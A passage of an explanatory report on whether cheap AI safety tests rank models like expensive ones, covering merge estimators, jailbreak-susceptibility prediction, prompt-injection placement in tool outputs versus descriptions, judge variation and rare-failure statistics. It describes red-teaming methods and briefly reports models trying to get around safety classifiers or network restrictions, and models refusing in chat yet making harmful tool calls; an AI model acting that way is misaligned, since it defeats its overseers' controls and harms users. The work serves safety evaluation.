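Here $n$ of the $N$ questions have answers, $\bar{Y}$ is the share of those answers that are correct, and $\bar{p}$ is the average predicted probability of a correct answer on the rest. Suppose a merge answers 10 of 20 questions correctly, and the predicted average for the other 980 is 40%. The estimate is then 40.2%, which comes almost entirely from the predictions. A second version guards against a poorly fitting predictor by averaging this estimate with the observed 50%, which gives 45.1%.

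*Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026), a thesis by one of the MERGE³ researchers, reports that this second version's errors averaged 4.6 percentage points across five benchmarks, compared with 5.5 for a similar estimator without the mixing assumption. The second version also ranked merges better in every setting, although the test used only six merged models.

The table shows the results of the full search for a model that solves maths problems in Japanese. The accuracy figures are for problems that the search had not used.

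| Questions per merge | Merges tested | Estimated time | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (earlier search) | 1,000 | 62 days | 49% |
| 100 | 175 | 21 hours | 42% |
| 50 | 175 | 12 hours 20 minutes | 38% |
| 30 | 175 | 10 hours 30 minutes | 38% |
| 20 | 175 | 10 hours 15 minutes | 34% |

The shorter test made each merge 12 to 25 times faster to process. The rest of the time saved came from testing fewer merges, which may also explain part of the lost accuracy. The last four rows are a fairer test of the evaluator because they differ only in the number of questions. Going from 20 questions to 100 doubled the time and raised the final accuracy by 8 points.

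Mencattini and colleagues also present a theorem about the search, for scores where lower is better. According to the theorem, if the estimate for each merge is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average, the best estimated score will on average be within $\epsilon$ of the best true score. The proof reverses an inequality, and the result is false in general because of the winner's curse. With a hundred equally good merges and independent, normally distributed errors, the gap would be about $3\epsilon$. The real gap is probably smaller because estimates based on the same questions have related errors, but the winner still needs to be re-evaluated.

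### Does safety mix linearly?

MERGE³ predicts capability. One of its five benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is also in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety suite, but it measures truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The mixing assumption may not hold for refusals, and the evidence is indirect.

The closest test is in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), which merges each of two instruction-tuned models with its own base model (the version before instruction tuning) in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell and then levelled off near the base model's score of roughly 43–60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed. Safety scores therefore don't follow a straight line between the two merged models. The levelling off is also hard to reconcile with an ability that changes steadily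 with the mix. The formula that turns ability into probability is curved, so a steady change in ability could produce a curved score, but for any single question the curve is steepest near 50%, about where the scores levelled off.

The merging method also affects safety, so a predictor fitted to merges of one type may misjudge merges of another. *SafeMERGE* (2025) examines a technique that tries to restore a fine-tuned model's safety by subtracting a harmful direction from its weights. Plain linear merging kept the model useful but made it significantly more harmful, while a variant that drops some of the weight changes was safer but worse at its task.

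*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that merging can also improve safety, but that most methods for safe merging were tested only with fixed prompts on narrow sets of models or skills. None of these results compares the fitted safety ability of a merged model with those of its parents. A team could make this comparison by running the full evaluation on a few merged models and checking whether the predictor ranks them correctly.

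It could also look at individual requests. Crisostomi counts the questions that at least one parent answered correctly but the merged model got wrong. The safety equivalent is the number of harmful requests that a parent refused but the merged model answers. An average score can hide these failures if the merged model improves on other requests.

### Predicting attack success from similar models

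Item response theory reduces each response to a 0 or a 1. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) also uses the text of the responses. The idea is that jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to break its safety rules, probably succeed at similar rates on models with similar responses.

They send the same $m$ prompts, called probes, to every model. A separate program, an embedding model, turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar meanings get similar lists. If $\mu_{ij}$ is the average list for model $i$ on probe $j$, the distance between models $i$ and $k$ is

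$$D_{ik} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{ij}-\mu_{kj}\rVert^2}$$

Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, then gives each model a position in eight dimensions that preserves these distances as well as possible, like drawing a map from a table of distances between towns. The predictor estimates a new model's attack success rate from its position. In one test, the prediction was the average rate of the five nearest models.

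Helm and colleagues collected responses to 2,622 prompts from 79 models. They split the models at random into 50 for training and 29 for testing, and repeated this 200 times with between 1 and 100 probes. They also combined the prediction from the map with the failure rate observed on the probes, using weights fitted to the training data. The observed rate got 17% of the weight with one probe and 84% with fifty.

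Compared with the observed rate alone, this combination reduced the mean absolute error by 5.2 percentage points with five probes, 2.4 with ten and 0.3 with fifty. The map helps most with few probes because the observed rate is noisier. For a model with a true rate of 50%, the observed rate is off by about 19 points on average with five probes and about 6 with fifty. Adding a Rasch prediction gave the best results, with an error of 10.8 points at five probes, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

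Like mean squared error, these errors don't measure whether the predictor ranks the models correctly. Helm and colleagues tested ordering by checking how well the predictor identified the most susceptible quarter of the models. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the predictor ranks every model in that quarter above all the others and about 0.25 if it ranks at random. With five probes, the map alone scored 0.67 and the observed rate 0.59. Combined, they scored 0.84 with ten probes and 0.94 with fifty.

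This is good evidence that a few probes can identify the worst models. But a team looking for the safest model needs the safest ones ranked correctly, and a predictor could score 1 on this test while ordering those at random.

Helm and colleagues also tested 100 versions of one small model that differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. This test was harder, and it is closer to what a team faces when choosing among its own candidates. The combination scored 0.62 with five probes, 0.73 with ten and 0.86 with fifty, even though the attack success rates ranged from 22% to 80%.

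Harmless probes predicted attack success about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues conclude that the map reflects a model's general behaviour more than its specific weaknesses. Using harmless probes makes testing easier, but the result also suggests that the map could miss a candidate that behaves normally except in one dangerous area.

### Candidates safer than any in the data

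A team usually hopes to find a candidate safer than all its earlier models, but a learned predictor has the least data on such candidates. Some predictors can't score them correctly. For example, a predictor might average the attack success rates of the five nearest models. If the five safest models in the data average 8%, it can never predict less than 8%. It would give the same score to two candidates with true rates of 1% and 6% if both had those five models as neighbours.

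Item response theory has no such floor, but its test requests become less useful as models get safer. In the Rasch model, a request of difficulty 0 gives 0.25 units of information about a model with an ability of 0, but only 0.018 about a safer model with an ability of 4. It would take about 14 such requests to learn as much about the safer model. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that a request's difficulty and discrimination are relative to the models used to fit them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a short test may not stay informative for future models.

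Studies of capability benchmarks have measured how much accuracy predictors lose on models better than those they were fitted to. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fits predictors to models drawn from the bottom 50% or 70% by score and tests them on the top 30%. Averaging a model's scores on a random sample of questions gave lower error and higher rank correlation than all but one of the more complex methods. The methods it beat included gp-IRT, the estimator that MERGE³ adapts.

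The exception was augmented inverse probability weighting, which corrects its predictions using the new model's own answers. For $n$ randomly chosen questions out of $N$, the estimate is

$$\hat{z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(y_i-\hat{p}_i)$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen questions, $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted result on question $i$ and $y_i$ the actual one. Suppose a predictor fitted to less safe models expects a candidate to fail 25% of all requests and 27% of those in the sample, but it fails only 10% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 25 + (10 − 27), or 8%. The correction removes an error that is the same on every request, so the estimate can fall below anything in the training data.

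*Zipbench* (2026) reports smaller losses for some methods. It fits each predictor to the weakest 75% of models and tests it on stronger ones. The mean error was 3.9 percentage points for tinyBenchmarks, which uses item response theory, and 3.2 for the paper's own method. But the two versions of SparseEval, another method for shortening benchmarks, had mean errors of 14 and 28 points. The two studies split their models differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even an error of 3 or 4 points could put the safest candidates in the wrong order if their attack success rates are only a point or two apart.

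Comparing models directly may carry over better to more capable models. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges compare pairs of models by their answers to tests that have become too easy for scores to tell the models apart. Predictions based on these comparisons remained useful for models more capable than those used for calibration. But the errors varied greatly between release periods and were larger for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

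All three studies measured capability, so a team can't assume the same losses for safety scores. The team can measure the losses for safety by setting aside the safest of its fully evaluated models, fitting the predictor to the rest, and checking whether it ranks the models set aside correctly. A random split like Helm and colleagues' doesn't test this, because it usually leaves some very safe models in the training data. Retraining on re-evaluated candidates would add the data the predictor lacks, if the first version shortlists some of the safest ones.

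## Do cheap safety tests put models in the same order as expensive ones?

A team can run a cheaper test on the candidate itself instead of predicting its safety from earlier models. In one comparison, plain harmful requests put models in almost the same order as six automated attacks did, in less than a thousandth of the time. In another, moving an attack to a different part of the input, with its wording unchanged, reversed the order of nearly half of all pairs of models.

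### Asking directly

Beyer and colleagues provide the best evidence that a test can rank models well even when its scores are badly wrong. They ran their full evaluation on 33 open models and 300 harmful requests, which took more than seven million attack attempts, and then ran the three faster tests on the same models. The full evaluation takes 1,731 seconds per request, while an embedding-space attack takes about five seconds and prefilling or direct prompting takes one second. Testing forty candidates on all 300 requests would take under three and a half hours with direct prompting, compared with eight months for the full evaluation.

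Most models complied with fewer than 5% of direct requests, and the six attacks broke the more compliant models almost every time. A straight line therefore fit the relationship between direct-request rates and the full results poorly. But direct requests gave the best ranking across model families, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Their Kendall correlation was 0.83, so more than nine in ten pairs of models were in the right order. The other two cheap tests succeeded more often and fit a line better, but their Spearman correlations were only 0.79 and 0.90.

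Direct prompting is thus a real counterpart of the invented surrogate Q, whose scores were far too low but in the right order. A simple calculation suggests why this can happen. If an attacker gets $K$ attempts at a request and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$g(p) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

With 727 attempts, as in the full evaluation, $g$ is 52% when $p$ is 0.1% and 97% when $p$ is 0.5%. Two models with these values of $p$ would look nearly perfect on a single attempt and bad after 727, but both tests put them in the same order because $g$ is strictly increasing.

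The formula is only a rough guide, because the six attacks aren't 727 copies of the direct request. The order can also change if the models' failures are spread differently across requests. Suppose model A always complies with 3 of 100 requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying each time it gets any request. With one attempt per request, A fails on 3% of requests and B on 1%. With 727 attempts per request, A still fails on 3%, but B fails on more than 99%.

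Beyer and colleagues also compared variants of a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, some trained for safety and others for capability. This is closer to the choice a developer faces. Direct prompting had a Pearson correlation of only 0.62 for these variants, because several had direct rates near zero, but it ranked them at least as well as the other cheap tests.

They then tested checkpoints from circuit breaking, a kind of safety training that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. They trained the same Llama model for between 1 and 300 steps and ran the full evaluation at several points. All three cheap tests rose and fell with the full result. According to the main text, direct prompting had significantly higher rank correlations than the other two tests, but a figure caption describes all three as similarly predictive.

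This was probably an easy test. Safety training is meant to make each checkpoint safer than the last, so a team might have ranked the checkpoints nearly as well by counting training steps. Checkpoints from ordinary fine-tuning would be harder to rank, because that training can make a model either safer or less safe.

Most of the 33 models have fewer than 10 billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Beyer and colleagues call for tests with other model sizes and attacks. Direct prompting needs at least 50 requests to rank models better than the embedding-space attack does, because with fewer requests a robust model's measured rate is often zero.

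The cheap and expensive tests also used the same 300 requests and the same judges, two classifiers that both had to flag a response for it to count as harmful. If the judges misclassified one model's answers, they would probably do so in both tests, so the rankings would still agree. The high correlation therefore shows that a cheap attack can stand in for expensive ones, but not that other requests or judges would give the same order.

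### The same attack in a different place

Many models now work as agents, which use tools such as a calendar or a bank account. An attacker who can't talk to the agent directly can hide instructions in the material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The usual test puts these instructions in a tool's output, such as the text of an email. They can also go in the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does.

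Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, compared the two placements on 13 models. They used AgentDojo, a simulated environment whose four sets of tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work. The injected text presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before anything else. The text, the tasks and the automatic check for success were the same in both placements.

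Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.10 between the two rankings. For unrelated rankings of 13 models, the correlation would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the ranking from one placement barely predicted the ranking from the other. The share of pairs that changed order ranged from 38.5% on the travel tasks to 57.7% on the office tasks.

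The table shows average attack success rates for five of the models. The last column averages the higher of the two rates from each set of tasks.

| Model | Text in tool output | Text in tool description | Worse placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 29.4% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 54.9% |

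Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 moved the most, in opposite directions. A different one of the 13 models ranks safest in each column: GPT-5.4 for tool outputs, Llama-3.3-70B for tool descriptions and Ministral-3B for the worse placement. Ministral-3B may rank safest partly because it is less capable, since an attack counts as a success only if the model carries out the attacker's task.

Of the 35 swaps, 19 involve Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-4.1. Without those two models, 16 of the 55 pairs (29%) still change order, so the instability isn't confined to them.

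An attacker who can choose will use the worse placement, so a team may care most about how models rank by their worse placement. The usual test with tool outputs gets 15 of the 78 pairs in that ranking wrong (19.2%). This is much better than 44.9%, mainly because most of the models were more vulnerable through tool outputs, so the usual test already measured their worse placement. Gemini-3-Flash is involved in 11 of the 15 errors. The usual test ranked it second safest, although its rate in the worse placement was the highest.

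A team that shortlisted the two models with the lowest rates for tool outputs would have included the most vulnerable model. An overall correlation would still make these rates look like a fairly good surrogate, and without Gemini-3-Flash they would misorder only 4 of 66 pairs of models.

### Interaction between model and test

Statisticians describe this pattern as an interaction between model and test. It is easiest to see by splitting the score of model $m$ on test $t$ into four parts:

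$$y_{mt} = \mu + a_m + b_t + c_{mt}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all models and tests, $a_m$ is how far the model's average lies above or below $\mu$, and $b_t$ is the same difference for the test's average. The interaction, $c_{mt}$, is whatever remains. It is large if a model does much better or worse on one test than its general safety and the test's general difficulty would suggest.

On any one test, the difference between models $i$ and $j$ is

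$$y_{it}-y_{jt} = (a_i-a_j) + (c_{it}-c_{jt})$$

When two models are compared on the same test, the test's difficulty cancels out, as does any error shared by both models. Their order changes between two tests only if the interaction between model and test outweighs the general difference between the models on one of the tests.

The safety order of Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 reverses between the tool-output and tool-description tests. Averaged over both placements, their rates are 41.7% and 30.9%, where lower is safer. The interaction between model and placement shifts this difference of about 11 points by 57 points in either direction. Gemini-3-Flash is therefore 46 points safer than GPT-4.1 on the tool-output test and 68 points less safe on the tool-description test.

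This may explain the contrast with direct prompting. A weaker form of the same test mostly changes $b_t$, so it tends to keep the models in the same order, but a different kind of test can change $c_{mt}$, and therefore the order, because models have different weak points.

An interaction is harmless if it leaves the models in the same order. Suppose two models comply with 1% and 4% of direct requests, and with 30% and 90% under heavy attack. The gap grows from 3 points to 60, which the formula counts as interaction, but the order is the same. As in the invariance argument, a strictly increasing curve can turn one pair of scores into the other, which would be impossible if the models had swapped places. A team therefore needs to check whether models change places, not whether the gap between them grows or shrinks.

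Sakib and colleagues also tested for an interaction between placement and language model. They fitted two statistical models to the results of 6,830 attack attempts, one that let the effect of placement differ between language models and one that didn't, and measured how much better the first fitted. This statistic would average about 12 if placement affected all 13 language models alike, but it was 1,036. An appendix gives a different figure for the same kind of test, but it is just as decisive. The interaction between language models and the attacker's goals was even larger, so changing the harmful actions in a test might also reorder the models.

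Whether a model is more vulnerable through tool descriptions or tool outputs can also depend on the setting. In a small repeat of the experiment outside AgentDojo, Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable through descriptions and GPT-4.1 through outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been much more vulnerable through outputs, was now more vulnerable through descriptions.

When models change places like this, which one is safer on average depends on how much weight each attack placement gets. Gemini-3-Flash has the lower overall rate if more than about 60% of attacks come through tool outputs, and otherwise GPT-4.1 does. GPT-4.1 is also safer if attackers always choose the placement each model handles worse. A team therefore has to make an assumption about how attackers will behave before it can say which model is safer.

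In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) estimated how much a developer can learn from a single number. He tested six models on benchmarks of four properties: social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and refusal of harmless requests. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model and may, for example, split a task among several copies of it.

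His measure, the generalizability coefficient $G$, is the share of the variation in models' average scores that would carry over to other tests of the same sort. Leaving out smaller terms for the scaffolds, it is

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{benchmark}}/n}$$

where the first variance measures general differences between models, the second measures the interaction, and $n$ is the number of benchmarks. Without interaction, $G$ would be 1. Gringras estimated it at 0.25. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59% of the random variation. His figures imply that general safety differed between models by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation), while the interaction was about 9 points. Adding benchmarks averages out some of the interaction, but even twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds would raise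 $G$ only to about 0.51.

This estimate is very uncertain. It comes from five models, because one had no sycophancy results, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.88. The benchmarks also measure very different properties, so some disagreement is expected. Gringras therefore concludes only that the evidence doesn't support basing a release decision on one composite score.

His results also show that the order of models can change even when the average score barely does. A scaffold in which several copies of the model work together lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. But among the four lowest-scoring models, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 fell from above DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 to below both. These four were within 7 points of one another, so fairly small differences in the scaffold's effect on each model were enough to reorder them.

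Another scaffold, called map-reduce, made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse on sycophancy and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better, on the same questions. One likely reason is that this scaffold splits up multiple-choice questions and drops the answer options from most of the pieces, so the copies of the model working on those pieces were in effect taking a different test.

### The same answers under different judges

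A team can also save money on the judge, for example by using a smaller model or by searching responses for refusal phrases. Judges differ in strictness, and if that were the only difference, switching judges would not change the order of the models.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the effects of prompts and scorers in five safety benchmarks that all base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark has its own prompts and its own scorer, which is a judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. They combined each benchmark's prompts with every scorer, making 25 tests, and ran them on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answers.

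The scorers differed greatly in strictness. On one set of prompts, four of them counted 12%, 29%, 35% and 45% of the answers as unsafe, and the fifth counted 97%. Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the fifth from the rankings because its scores differed too little between models. For 8 of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompts. They call this comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

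The order was more stable than the scores, at least at the two ends. The standard version of Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two models deliberately modified not to refuse requests were always among the four least safe. The seven models with average ranks between 5.9 and 10.5 moved much more. The least stable was a version fine-tuned for finance, whose rank ranged over nine places. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.6 places, compared with 3.7 for a model ranked at random. Another finance model and a medical one ranged over six places each.

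Similar models are always harder to rank, which explains part of the instability in the middle of the ranking, but probably not all of it. If the seven middle models were equally safe and clearly separated from the rest, chance could move one of them over seven places, but not nine. The scorers disagreed most about borderline answers, such as explanations of how a privacy violation works without instructions for carrying it out, or refusals followed by a discussion of the topic. If the specialist models gave more of these answers, changing the scorer would affect them more than the others, which is an interaction between model and scorer. This matters to developers because the models they are choosing between are often fine-tunes too.

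Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. For fraud, the rankings from different benchmarks had an average Spearman correlation of 0.84. For hate, harassment and violence it was 0.39, for political campaigning 0.37, and for privacy 0.29. A benchmark's privacy ranking resembled its own rankings for other harms (0.69) much more than another benchmark's privacy ranking. A team therefore can't assume that a cheap privacy test will rank models like an expensive one just because both are labeled as privacy tests.

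The wording of the judge's instructions can also change the scores, even when the judge stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (April 2026), Zhang wrote twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording.

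The order of the models hardly changed between wordings. The rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.89, so on average less than one of the fifteen pairs of models was ordered differently under two wordings. Most of the reversals involved middle-ranked models. When Zhang repeatedly drew new random samples from the 400 requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording in 84% of the samples.

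The judge had to assess each claim in a response separately under half of the wordings, and the response as a whole under the other half. The average harmful rates for four of the models show when an interaction affects the order.

| Judge's instructions | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess each claim | 23% | 15% | 11% | 3% |
| Assess the whole response | 30% | 17% | 17% | under 1% |

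Assessing whole responses instead of individual claims raised DeepSeek V3's rate and lowered MiniMax M2's, but the two were at least 20 points apart under both kinds of instructions, so their order stayed the same. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were only 4 points apart when the judge assessed each claim, so a smaller change in the difference between their rates eliminated the gap.

The safe end of the ranking is less certain than Zhang suggests by calling both ends stable. MiniMax M2 had the lowest rate under all twelve wordings, tied once with GPT-4.1. In the resampling, however, the order of these two models differed between at least two wordings in 52% of the samples. A team would need more requests to be sure which model has the lowest rate.

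Changing the judge model had a larger effect. When Zhang divided the twelve wordings among three judge models, the average Kendall correlation fell to 0.74, although this figure reflects differences in both model and wording.

Replacing the judge with a keyword search can be even worse. Gringras checked five of his exploratory findings with a classifier that recognises refusals by keywords. Using it instead of a language model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The errors of a keyword search depend on how each model phrases a refusal, so it isn't equally strict or lenient with every model.

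### What counts as the same test

So far, the explanation fits these results fairly well. Direct requests are a weaker form of the full evaluation, and they ranked the models in the same order. Different wordings for one judge mostly changed how strict it was and mostly kept the order. Different scorers also changed what counts as harm, and they reordered the models in the middle. However, the two placements of an injected text look like the same test but gave nearly unrelated rankings.

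This explanation is circular if "the same test" just means a test on which all models react alike, because such a test preserves the order by definition. For the explanation to be useful, a team has to judge in advance how similar two tests are, from features such as the requests, the route of the attack, the required behaviour and the judge. The injection experiment shows that a difference in one of these features can be enough to change the order.

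The behaviour a test requires can also matter. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that how often a model refused harmful requests in chat was a poor guide to how safely it used tools. Some models refused in words but made the harmful tool call anyway. In the most extreme case, a model did this for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat. This fits the explanation, since a chat test is a cheap substitute for an agent test but not a weaker form of it.

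*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) found that five test suites ranked 26 small models differently. On three of the suites, the rankings also changed substantially depending on how ambiguous answers were treated. By contrast, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated the cost of breaking the safeguards of four leading models and found the same order under every setting tested, though two models tied because no attack reliably broke their safeguards.

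The leaderboard also provides a closer parallel to direct prompting. Timm and colleagues built attacks from a pool of known techniques, first by combining them at random and then with guidance from experts. They compared success rates for the two models they could break across five areas of harm, which gave ten pairs of model and area. The random and expert attacks ranked these pairs almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, although the expert attacks succeeded more often. Random combination is therefore a weaker form of the expert test, and it kept the order as expected, but ten pairs from two models are a small sample.

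Beyer and colleagues also tried prefilling and embedding-space attacks as cheap tests. These are stronger than direct requests, and their success rates were closer to the full result, but they ranked the models less accurately. This fits the explanation if they exploit different weaknesses from those the six attacks target. Prefilling, for example, skips the opening words of the answer, where a model would normally refuse. But one of the two still had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, so a different kind of test can still put models in a similar order.

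A possible counterexample is a test in which the model writes no answer. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a model harmless prompts and jailbreaks, and record its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt, just before it would start to answer. They then measure how differently the activations develop for the two kinds of prompt. A larger difference should indicate a safer model. They report that the resulting rankings of more than 40 models closely match those from 20 attack strategies, at less than 1% of the cost.

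If this holds generally, a surrogate can keep the order without looking like the full evaluation. This surrogate may be closer to the full evaluation than it seems, because the model still reads jailbreak prompts, and the surrogate leaves out only the writing and judging of an answer. The models also included versions with their safety training removed, which are much easier to tell apart from well-trained models than forty similar checkpoints would be from each other. A model that recognises an attack internally but still complies would be a difficult case for this method.

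If a team's candidates share most of their training, they may also share their weak points. The interaction would then be small, and almost any cheap test would do. The evidence for this is mixed. Direct prompting ranked the variants of Llama 3 well, but it was the same kind of test as the full evaluation. Among Khan and Hadfield-Menell's models, the fine-tunes changed rank most. In the injection experiment, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 were weaker against different placements of the injection, though both come from the same developer. When Sakib and colleagues predicted a model's weaker placement without results from its family, a test based on that prediction did worse than one that always used tool outputs.

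Testing each model a little in both places worked better. Sakib and colleagues ran a few pairs of matched attacks on each model in each set of tasks, one attack in the tool output and the other in the description, then used whichever placement had succeeded more often for the rest of the test. On a scale where 0% means always using tool outputs and 100% means always choosing the more successful placement, one pair of attacks achieved 42%, five pairs 73% and ten pairs 80%. A team that doesn't know which kind of attack a candidate is weak against can therefore learn a good deal by spending a small part of its budget on each.

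## Why do rare failures upset a safety ranking?

Even the right kind of cheap test sometimes cannot rank a set of models, because well-trained models seldom fail and a short test may catch none of their failures. Those failures still matter. A model that fails once in a thousand attempts looks safe on a single try, but an attacker who can try ten thousand times will almost certainly succeed.

### Ties at zero

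Suppose one model fails on 1% of harmful prompts and another on 2%, and a team tests each on 50 random harmful prompts. A model with failure rate $p$ shows no failures on $n$ prompts with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the first model shows none 60% of the time and the second 36%. The test ranks the two correctly 47% of the time, ties them 35% of the time and reverses them 18% of the time.

The problem gets worse with more candidates. If forty models have failure rates spaced evenly from 0.1% to 2%, about 25 will show no failures on 50 prompts. A team that shortlists five of those at random has about a 20% chance of including the safest model, compared with 12.5% if it picked five without testing. Because of ties like these, direct prompting needed about 50 prompts to rank models well, and Beyer and colleagues expect that number to rise as models become more robust.

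A clean record does put a limit on the failure rate. The highest rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ for small $p$, the solution is

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures on 50 prompts, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 6%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 prompts without a failure.

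The same caution applies to repeated runs of one task. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, runs each attack four times and warns that four failures don't prove the agent is safe. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 24% chance of failing four times in a row.

Leading models already tie at zero on some tests. Timm and colleagues searched for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of harm. Among 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, they found 63 that worked on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after adding 500 combinations guided by experts. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of such random combinations would work on either model, but the test can't rank the two. They also found none for the models' predecessors,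 Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the test can't show whether the newer versions are safer. For models with no successful attacks, the leaderboard gives only a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak.

### The price of breaking a tie

To separate two failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a team needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

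prompts per model. For rates of 1% and 2%, this is about 2,300. For 0.1% and 0.2%, it is about 23,500.

Ranking two models takes fewer requests than proving that their failure rates differ. If the rates are 10% and 20%, testing each model on 100 requests gives the wrong order 2.3% of the time. At 1% and 2%, the same accuracy takes about 1,200 requests per model. Both tasks need about ten times as many requests each time the failure rates fall tenfold.

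Some failures of current models are much rarer than this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions the company monitored internally, a rate it calls comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also gives a figure below 0.01% for similar behaviour. A team would need about 30,000 completions without a failure to show that a rate is below 0.01%. To distinguish a rate of 0.01% from one of 0.005%, it would need about 470,000 completions from each model.

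If two such models fail at 1% and 2%, choosing the wrong one raises the failure rate by only one percentage point, but it adds 10,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests. A widely used model may well receive a million such requests.

### Estimating rare failures from an unsafe copy

A developer with access to a model's weights doesn't have to wait for rare failures to occur. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe copy of the model, sample answers from that, and correct for the difference. They create the copy by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. The estimate for one request is

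$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is an answer from the unsafe copy, $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not, and the fraction compares how likely the two models are to produce that answer.

For example, suppose the original model answers harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in ten. A sample of 500 answers from the original would probably contain no harmful ones, while the same number from the copy would contain about 50. If each of those 50 were a thousand times less likely under the original, the estimated rate for the original would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

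Angell and colleagues tested this on five open models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The estimates required 10 to 20 times fewer samples and generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. Such estimates could break many ties at zero, but the paper compares each one only with the true rate for the same model and doesn't test whether they rank models correctly. Each candidate needs its own unsafe copy, so the errors may differ enough between candidates to change the order.

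### Rankings that cross as attempts grow

As an earlier example showed, a model that always fails on a few prompts can swap ranks with one that fails occasionally on every prompt when an attacker gets repeated attempts, sometimes only a handful. Suppose model A always fails on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, while model B fails 0.5% of the time on every prompt. The table shows the share of prompts on which each model fails at least once, assuming independent attempts.

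| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 2% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99% |

Model B looks four times safer on one attempt, but it is less safe from the fifth attempt on. A surrogate that ranked the two models perfectly by their single-attempt rates would lead anyone worried about persistent attackers to choose the wrong one.

In general, if a model fails on prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected share of $n$ prompts on which it fails at least once in $K$ attempts is

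$$F(K) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^K$$

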